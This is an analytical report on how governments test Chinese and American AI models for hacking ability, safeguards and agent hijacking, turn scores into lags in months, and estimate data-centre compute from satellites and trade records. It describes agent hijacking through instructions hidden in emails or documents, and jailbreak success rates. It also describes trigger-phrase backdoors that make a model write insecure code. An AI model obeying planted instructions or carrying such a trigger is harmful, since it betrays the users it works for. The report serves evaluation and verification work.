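The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3, and by Moonshot's figures the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Developers can also leave out whole subjects. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. A foreign security agency cares most about these subjects, and it can test an open-weight model on them itself.

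### A government test, step by step

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good guide to such tests because it describes the set-up in detail. CAISI began by downloading the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. A tester should read the licence first. Forkast (2026) reports that Moonshot chose a modified MIT licence for Kimi K3. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, copy and alter the material for any purpose. Some developers are stricter. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withheld rights from individuals and companies based in the European Union, so a public body there would have had to ask Meta before testing the model.

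CAISI then installed the model on cloud servers under its own control and sent nothing to Z.ai's service. This keeps the questions secret from the developer and ensures that the tester is examining the published model, not a version with extra filters or unannounced updates. However, the results are weak evidence about the service most customers use. CAISI warns that tests of the developer's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

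Some choices about how to run a large model can accidentally lower its score. CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve the same version to its users. CAISI also followed Z.ai's recommended settings. Reproducing Z.ai's published scores was partly a check on CAISI's setup, since a badly configured model would have scored lower.

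The next step is to choose tasks. CAISI used nine capability benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics, and separate tests for safeguards and agent hijacking. Most of the capability benchmarks are public, so other people can repeat the tests, but developers can train on them. In PortBench, the main private one, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result.

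The next step is to elicit the model's capabilities. For tasks that take many steps, CAISI put each model in a simple loop in which it reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and continues. Every model had the same budget, for example a million tokens per task on PortBench, and text the model read counted for less than text it wrote. Small details can affect scores. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics problems, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

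A model's score is hard to interpret without scores from other models. CAISI tested the American closed models through their developers' cloud services, with the outer filters switched off for the capability tests. For the safeguard tests, it left those filters on, as they are for the public, and ran GLM-5.2 as downloaded, with no filters added. This setup is realistic, but because only the American models had filters, the difference in results does not measure how carefully each company trained its model. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them.

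CAISI's report is dated 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. CAISI published the scores, budgets and statistical method, but withheld the private test questions because publishing them would have spoiled them as tests.

### Kimi K3

The British and American institutes had less time to test Kimi K3 and worse access to it, and they published their results a week after Moonshot opened its service on 16 July 2026.

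Their main benchmark was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

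Because the percentages include partial credit, they understate the difference in how often the models reached the final stage, which lets an attacker take over the target. Controlling a browser, for example, gives an attacker much more than crashing it. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

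The second test used the simulated company network, which has about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all the steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The result does not extend to well-guarded organisations, because the simulated network has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

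The two institutes' scores for GLM-5.2 give a rough idea of how much the set-up affects results. CAISI's report of 8 July gives the model a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, while the Kimi K3 assessment gives it 24.4%. The three-point difference is small compared with the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the American models, but larger than the stated error would suggest.

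### DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its first large study of Chinese models, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

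Later studies found steady improvement in Chinese models. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest advance on DeepSeek V3.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced it as the most capable Chinese model in April 2026. V4 Pro was also cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 CAISI had found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

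### From a score to a lag in months

Officials usually want to know how many months one country is behind another, and testers have two ways to turn scores into months. Both are easier with a single score for each model. CAISI calculates one with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

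*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's estimated odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

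The simpler way to calculate a lag is to compare release dates. The tester finds the oldest leading model that performs about as well as the one under test and counts the months between the two releases. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, so its lag was about eight months.

The alternative is to divide the score gap by the rate at which the frontier is rising. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, and found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, which it notes is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models about eight months apart, which implies a trend of roughly 12 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point gap is a lag of about eight months.

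Epoch's figure for the average lag over the same period is four months. Part of the difference may come from the rough trend, which is based on two models from one company. But the two methods also measure different things, so their results differ when progress is uneven. If the best closed model improves by 8 points overnight, the score gap grows immediately, and so does the lag calculated by dividing that gap by the trend. The lag based on release dates hardly changes at first, because the open model still matches a closed model that is only a few months old. It then grows by a month every month until an open model catches up. An official who wants to know when today's best abilities will be freely available should therefore be careful with a lag based on dates, since it measures how long open models took to match an earlier and perhaps easier level.

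### Why the estimates differ

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows how much the measured gap between open-weight models and the frontier depends on the tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, which require long plans, it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep to a plan.

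| Source | Model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, including hacking | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects; hacking alone | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks; simulated networks | 4 months; almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |

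The six and four months in CAISI's row for GLM-5.2 are the gaps between its release date and those of the American models that CAISI named as its equals. The British and American institutes agree closely about this model's hacking ability. AISI's "four to seven months" and CAISI's "eight months" seem to disagree mostly because the institutes compared different models on different subjects.

They seem to disagree more about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag on hacking had narrowed from the 6–10 months it measured through most of 2025. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, read CAISI's results as showing a widening gap. Both could be right, since CAISI's chart covers more subjects and shows scores as well as dates. AISI also cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that closed models made in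 April 2026.

Later reports mostly suggest a longer lag. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Later in the autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricted rented chips and its companies made distillation harder. Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September, although the model itself had not become worse.

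These numbers affect policy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the permitted slowdown depends on the lead, the difference between four months and eight matters a great deal, and much of that difference comes from the choice of tests and method. Statistical error matters less, because the frontier rose by about 460 points on CAISI's scale in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the stated error of 28 points for V4 Pro equals about two weeks of progress.

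### Objections to the tests

Weak elicitation probably makes open-weight models look slightly worse than they are. AISI says this about its own results, because it did not tune its set-up to each model. Neither institute retrained a model to be better at hacking, which a hostile state with the weights could do. Equal token budgets may also favour expensive models. AISI estimates that one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro, although extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

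Contamination, by contrast, can inflate a model's score. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, so that the model can answer from memory. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came within five points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, but was 16 points behind it on the private PortBench. The wider gap may simply mean that PortBench separates strong models from middling ones better, since OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as V4 Pro on both benchmarks (73% and 41%, against 74% and 44%). The gap is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek trained on the public test. Private tests are still the best protection against contamination, but outsiders have to trust the government that wrote them.

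Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that Chinese models' behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. A developer could, for example, train a model to write insecure code when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase would be unlikely to discover this behaviour. Researchers who have the weights can also look for such behaviour in the model's internal workings, but no current method can show that a large model has no hidden behaviour.

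A test of published weights cannot measure what a developer has kept back, and there seems to be no public evidence on whether Chinese or American companies hold back more.

The remaining objection is that CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, which gives a Chinese reader reason to be suspicious of its findings. The White House has instructed it to assess "adversary AI", and when its 2025 DeepSeek study came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI also counted how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it judged inaccurate, but the study's headline findings included no matching test for American narratives.

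The measurements look more reliable than the announcement. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results. It has also published findings that favour Chinese developers, including V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's better resistance to hijacking than other open-weight models. AISI, working for a different government, got similar results on hacking. Anyone who doubts the results can download the same weights and repeat the public parts of the tests, a safeguard that tests of closed models lack. It would also help if an institute in a third country held the private questions and ran them on both sides' models.

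### Assessments within 72 hours

Because an open-weight release cannot be undone, some people want governments to assess new models much faster. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major release. The assessment would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking, according to a Chinese article about the report, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CNAS estimates that Chinese models are 3 to 12 months behind American ones.

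The record so far suggests that three days is enough for a warning but not for a full assessment. The Kimi K3 study took seven days and relied on two tests, and CAISI needed about three weeks for GLM-5.2. In 72 hours, a team with servers ready could check its configuration, run automated benchmarks and make a few attempts at a simulated network. It could not do much tailored elicitation or look for hidden behaviour, so early scores would tend to be too low, and a reassuring result would be the most likely to need correction. The proposal seems sensible if the first report states only a minimum level of capability and a fuller one follows within about a month. Developers could make the deadline easier to meet by giving institutes the weights a few weeks before release, but they would have to agree to do so.

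### Closed models through a paid account

A foreign tester without an invitation can examine a closed model only as a customer, with the filters on, and the company can change the model between tests. The company's rules will normally forbid requests for malware or help with weapons, so a test of dangerous abilities looks like misuse and may get the account closed. A paid account is better suited to testing general skills, such as mathematics and programming, and to measuring how often the product refuses requests.

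Some governments cannot become customers. Anthropic does not allow use of its services in China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries*, 2026). Since September 2025 it has also refused companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions. Anthropic would therefore turn away a Chinese ministry that registered truthfully, as well as a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary acting for the ministry.

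American officials can download and test most of the leading Chinese models without asking anyone. Chinese officials can read system cards and test the weaker models that American companies publish, but they have no comparable lawful way to test the leading American ones. China's commerce ministry has called the regional bans "unfair terms" in a statement translated in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The companies have a reason for the bans, but one effect is that Beijing must rely on American developers' own claims or on espionage to assess the leading models.

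Breaking terms of service is normally a breach of contract, and the company can close the account and sue. In 2022 a federal court in California found that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and using fake accounts. An appeals court had earlier thought that copying public profiles was probably not a computer crime, but that reasoning may not apply to an AI service that requires a login. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to bring computer-crime charges merely for violating the terms of a generally available web service. A tester who gives a false location to get an account has therefore probably broken a contract, but prosecution seems unlikely unless the tester does something worse, such as using a stolen payment card.

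### Evaluation and distillation

A tester and a company distilling a model may send it the same question. The main difference is that the tester scores the answer, while the company uses it to train another model. Distillation is lawful and common when a developer applies it to its own models or has permission, but American companies' terms generally forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models.

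Companies cannot observe a user's purpose directly, so they look at volume and deception. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A normal evaluation is far smaller. AISI's 70 short tasks, with five attempts each, come to 350 attempts. CAISI allowed up to 300 messages for each of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, or at most 12,300 messages. Even a very large evaluation, with 1,000 tasks at 300 messages each, would produce 300,000 exchanges, less than a fiftieth of the total Anthropic alleged.

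Volume does not always distinguish evaluation from distillation, however. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share is within the range of a very large evaluation, and the case against it rests more on the false accounts and the kind of answers it sought. Counting tokens instead would also be misleading, because a model reads and writes a great deal during a long task. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network can use a billion tokens.

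A government that wants its testing recognised as such can register under its own name, tell the company roughly how many queries to expect and keep the answers away from domestic developers. These steps do not prove the government's purpose, but they avoid deceiving the company and let it object beforehand.

### The accusation of September 2026

The American government accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in April, when Michael Kratsios of the White House said that it let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI made a more detailed accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek,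 Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also claimed that distillation formed the core of the companies' development strategy.

The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless, described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but offered to discuss AI risks. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says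 US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

The ministry's statement combines a denial with a defence of the practice, and does not address the alleged fraudulent accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations earlier, and Anthropic gave account and query counts, so it seems likely that substantial distillation took place. However, the companies are not neutral, and outsiders cannot inspect their logs. It is much harder to establish that distillation is the core of Chinese development, because that requires knowing how well the models would have performed without it. Chinese developers also publish research and train very large models of their own.

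If Chinese models owe much of their performance to the outputs of American models, better defences at American companies should lengthen China's lag, and an estimate from the summer of 2026 would overstate how quickly Chinese developers can advance alone. If the models owe little to those outputs, the lag should stay about the same. Tests of new Chinese models over the next year or so will provide some evidence, but testers may struggle to separate the effects of better defences from those of tighter chip limits, which are being introduced at the same time.

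## Estimating computing power from satellites, electricity and trade records

Outsiders estimate how many chips a foreign developer has by photographing data centres from orbit, working out how much electricity each site can use and converting that figure into a number of chips. They then check the result against permits, company accounts and trade figures.

### Why satellites may look where aircraft may not

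International law treats photography from orbit differently from photography from aircraft. Under Article 1 of the Chicago Convention on civil aviation (1944), every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Article 3 bars foreign military, customs and police aircraft from that airspace without special permission, and Article 36 lets a state restrict photography even from aircraft it has admitted.

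Article I of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) leaves outer space free for all states to explore and use, and Article II forbids any of them to claim part of it, so a state needs no permission to fly a satellite over another country's data centre. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not mention photographing the ground, which both superpowers were already doing from satellites when they signed.

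The UN General Assembly's 1986 principles on remote sensing, which lawyers also often cite, give military observation little support. They are not binding in themselves, and they define remote sensing as observation to improve natural resource management, land use and the protection of the environment. Counting a rival's cooling units hardly fits that definition. The principles are more useful as evidence that states declined to require a country's consent before others photographed it, as some developing countries had wanted. The final text only entitles the country to obtain the data about its own territory at a reasonable price. The legal case for reconnaissance satellites therefore rests mainly on Article I and on decades of practice that other states have accepted.

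No treaty fixes the height at which airspace ends, but many lawyers use 100 kilometres, and imaging satellites orbit several hundred kilometres up. The American U-2 that Soviet forces shot down in May 1960 was flying in Soviet airspace at about 21 kilometres, and Eisenhower stopped the flights. That August, an American satellite returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to such satellites once it had its own. In early 2023, a Chinese balloon crossed the United States at about 18 kilometres. The United States called it a violation of American sovereignty and shot it down off South Carolina, while China said it was a civilian weather airship blown off course. Chinese satellites had been photographing the same territory for years without comparable American protest.

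A government without its own satellites can buy images from private companies, but it then depends on the government that licenses them. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for authorising and supervising private satellites, so the licensing state can restrict sales. In March 2025, for example, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government system.

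### From a photograph to megawatts

Epoch AI runs the best-documented public effort to measure AI data centres from outside. Its *Methodology* describes the steps, which begin with finding a site through news reports, company announcements, permits or older images. When analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched free satellite images of the county for newly cleared land. They then compared the buildings there with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

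Analysts can distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images by its combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators and a nearby substation. Chinese substations often have roofs, but the cables coming out of them remain visible. Images taken over time also show when builders cleared the land, closed the roof and installed the cooling.

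Cooling is the most useful feature because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products then gives the cooling capacity of each unit, and

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware alone. The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling water flow given in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity.

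Misidentifying equipment can cause large errors in power estimates. When Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images, so other analysts may find this step hard to repeat.

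Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This estimate may be a little optimistic, because the group adjusted its cooling model to fit some of the cases it uses as checks.

### A worked example: Colossus 2

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed its capacity as about 946 MW in both September and November. By November, an Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana had overtaken it with 1,037 MW. The latest image used for the Colossus 2 figure dates from 23 June.

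The compute of a training run is

*C* = *N* × *P* × *u* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* the peak speed of each, *u* the share of that peak which the run achieves and *t* its length in seconds.

The owner's share-offering document helps estimate *N*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the document's description of a first cluster with about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean server power, which works out to 1.91 kilowatts per chip. Switches and other computing equipment add about 14%, bringing the total to 2.18 kilowatts per chip. Dividing 946 MW by this total gives about 434,000 chips.

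This agrees with the minimum of 440,000 that the document implies, but that proves little because Epoch AI based the 946 MW largely on the same document. The images provide a more independent check. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power, or 390,000 chips, and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, gives a higher count of roughly 550,000 chips.

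For *P*, Epoch AI's figures imply 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip. This is the speed with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but faster to process, and which the group believes most frontier training now uses. No chip keeps up its peak speed throughout a real run. Meta reported achieving 38–43% of the 16-bit peak when it trained Llama 3, and the share is usually lower at 8 bits, so 30% is a reasonable middle value for *u*. With a run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds,

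*C* = 434,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This is about 500 times the 10²⁵ FLOP that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives for the most powerful systems of 2024, but every quantity in the calculation is uncertain.

| Quantity | Middle value | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 946 MW | 676–1,324 MW (factor of 1.4) | Epoch AI's stated accuracy |
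| Peak speed per megawatt | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ per second | Factor of 1.2 | Assumed, with the chip type known |
| Share of peak achieved | 30% | 21–42% (factor of 1.4) | Assumed, from published training runs |
| Length of run | 90 days | 60–135 days (factor of 1.5) | Assumed |

If the four errors are independent, the logarithm of the combined uncertainty factor is the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms. This gives a factor of 1.9 and a range of 2.6 × 10²⁷ to 9.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Better photographs would reduce the uncertainty only slightly. Even if the analyst knew the number and type of chips exactly, the factor would still be 1.7, because most of the uncertainty comes from how the owner uses them.

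The calculation also assumes that a single run occupies the whole site, but Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the programming company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. If the largest run had a quarter of the chips, the middle estimate would fall to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An analyst who does not know how the users divide the site therefore has to allow for a range from under 10²⁷ to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

### The same method in Inner Mongolia

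Analysts have to infer more about Chinese sites because their owners publish less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates a Huawei site near Hohhot at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning its chips have the combined peak speed of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

The images of Horinger gave good evidence of which buildings were running. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan appears as coloured smears. Analysts saw these smears on one building in June 2025 and water vapour above its cooling towers in March 2026. A second building had cooling towers by then but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By May 2026 its fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so the analysts counted it as operational.

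According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 286 MW for four buildings, three of which were running. To check the power estimate, it compared this figure with a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators.

Identifying the chips inside is harder. Epoch AI inferred about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type, partly from estimates of Huawei's sales. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 1,175 at Colossus 2, so an analyst who wrongly assumed the newest Nvidia chips would overestimate Horinger's compute by a factor of about 2.5. That error is larger than the one expected from reading the cooling equipment.

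Official Chinese figures are a poor check on outside estimates because they often omit the precision of the arithmetic. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that the whole Horinger zone, which has 62 data centre projects at various stages, had 146,000 petaflops of computing power for AI (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site alone has 160,000 petaflops at 8 bits, which would be impossible if the official total were also at 8 bits. Chips typically run at about half that speed with 16-bit numbers, so if the officials were counting 16-bit operations, Huawei's site would account for a little over half the zone's total, which seems plausible.

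### Permits, customs data and accounts

Other records can confirm an estimate or reveal a site that nobody has photographed. A government can obtain some of these records even if the host country objects, but others are available only if the host publishes them.

| Record | What it adds | Is it public? | Can the host close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling, stage of construction | Yes, though sharp images cost money | No, but the satellite's licensing state can |
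| Planning and air-quality permits | Generators, blueprints, owner | Often in the United States; varies elsewhere | Yes |
| Grid records | Requested or actual demand | Partly | Yes |
| Customs data | Imports of chips and servers | Totals usually; single shipments seldom | Its own, but not its trading partners' |
| Chip sales and company accounts | Total supply, main owners | Yes, for listed companies | Only for companies under its own rules |
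| Bank reports | Large or unusual purchases | No | Yes, for its own banks |
| Thermal images | Whether equipment is running | Coarse ones from satellites | Only those that need aircraft or drones |

American permits are unusually informative about a data centre's power demand. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit that lists its diesel backup generators, and their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand. The largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that, so generator capacity is a less reliable guide than it used to be.

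Grid records can miss a large site altogether. Cleanview found that Colossus 2 took no power from the public utility, and the site's turbines are across the state border in Mississippi. Wasil and colleagues include grid data obtained by espionage among the methods a state can use alone, but a government acting lawfully has to rely on what the operator publishes.

Customs data works best when the host imports its chips. A sudden rise in imports of AI processors, well beyond what the known sites need, suggests that the host has other sites. If the host stops publishing its import figures, analysts can still use the export figures that Taiwan or Malaysia publishes. But customs data can miss chips that smugglers send through several countries under false descriptions, and it doesn't cover chips the host makes and uses domestically.

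Company accounts are useful because so few companies make the essential parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make the fast memory they need. Using Epoch AI's figures, it reports that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China with no owner identified, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its chip-ownership data likewise assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Sales figures can therefore give a reasonable national total without showing which laboratory has the chips.

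Chinese planning announcements and company records are also informative, but they mix existing computing capacity with capacity that is only planned. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), partly the work of a company that sells such intelligence, counted 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres. It found plans for more than 750 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), compared with a government target of 105 exaflops for 2025.

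Foreign analysts sometimes visit data centers in person. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes a visit by the research company SemiAnalysis to a campus in Ulanqab in September 2026. SemiAnalysis learned that the campus has no central chiller plant, which may make its cooling harder to interpret in satellite images.

### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

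Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the missing sites are probably not secret. The group concentrates on large sites and on the United States, and data centres below about 100 MW get less news coverage. A state that wanted to break an agreement would try much harder to hide its data centres.

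Koopmanschap and Barten, citing earlier work, put the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Running at 30% of peak speed for 90 days, that many chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A site at the limit could therefore train a model with several times the compute of the best systems of 2024, but it would need about 27 years to match the run calculated for Colossus 2. This is fairly reassuring for governments worried about a secret rival to today's largest projects, but much less so if smaller models can be dangerous.

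The 10 MW limit also holds only if cooling equipment reveals the site. Epoch AI acknowledges that standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans visible from outside, although one building can hold tens of thousands of chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. A state could also hide a data centre underground, inside a power station or beside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity.

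In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered whether a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s could be hidden on the seabed. The cluster would need 150–200 MW. Microsoft's largest underwater trial used 0.24 MW, so the cluster would need more than 600 capsules of that size. Power and cooling looked feasible, but repairs would be very difficult because technicians could not reach the cluster. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour.

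Once it was running, the underwater cluster would be hard to find. Teague and colleagues judge that satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water, and that listening for it would work only slightly better. Construction is the best time to look, because the builder needs pressure vessels from a small number of shipyards and ships that can lay heavy power cables. Teague and colleagues think there may be only 20 to 30 such ships in the world, and commercial ships broadcast their positions. They conclude that a state would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised building on land.

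Several researchers would therefore rather track chips than search for data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that chip production is concentrated enough to monitor, while many small data centres may be able to train one model together. They mention groups of about 5,000 chips. At one kilowatt per chip, each group would use only 5 MW. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to stronger methods, such as security features in chips and interviews with staff. However, most of those methods need the host country's agreement, and tracking new chips does not reveal chips that a state has already hidden.

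The 10 MW limit deserves less confidence than Epoch AI's estimates for known sites, because no published trial seems to exist in which analysts searched for a large AI data centre that someone was trying to hide. Two allied governments could arrange such a trial fairly easily, with one disguising a modest site and the other looking for it.

### What the image leaves out

A data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or rendering video. Fans and vapour show only that machines are on. The estimates above measure capacity, and actual use may be much lower. According to ABC Color, the Chinese company Tencent estimated that computing centres in China used less than 30% of their AI processors' capacity on average. Two countries with equal capacity could therefore do very different amounts of computing work.

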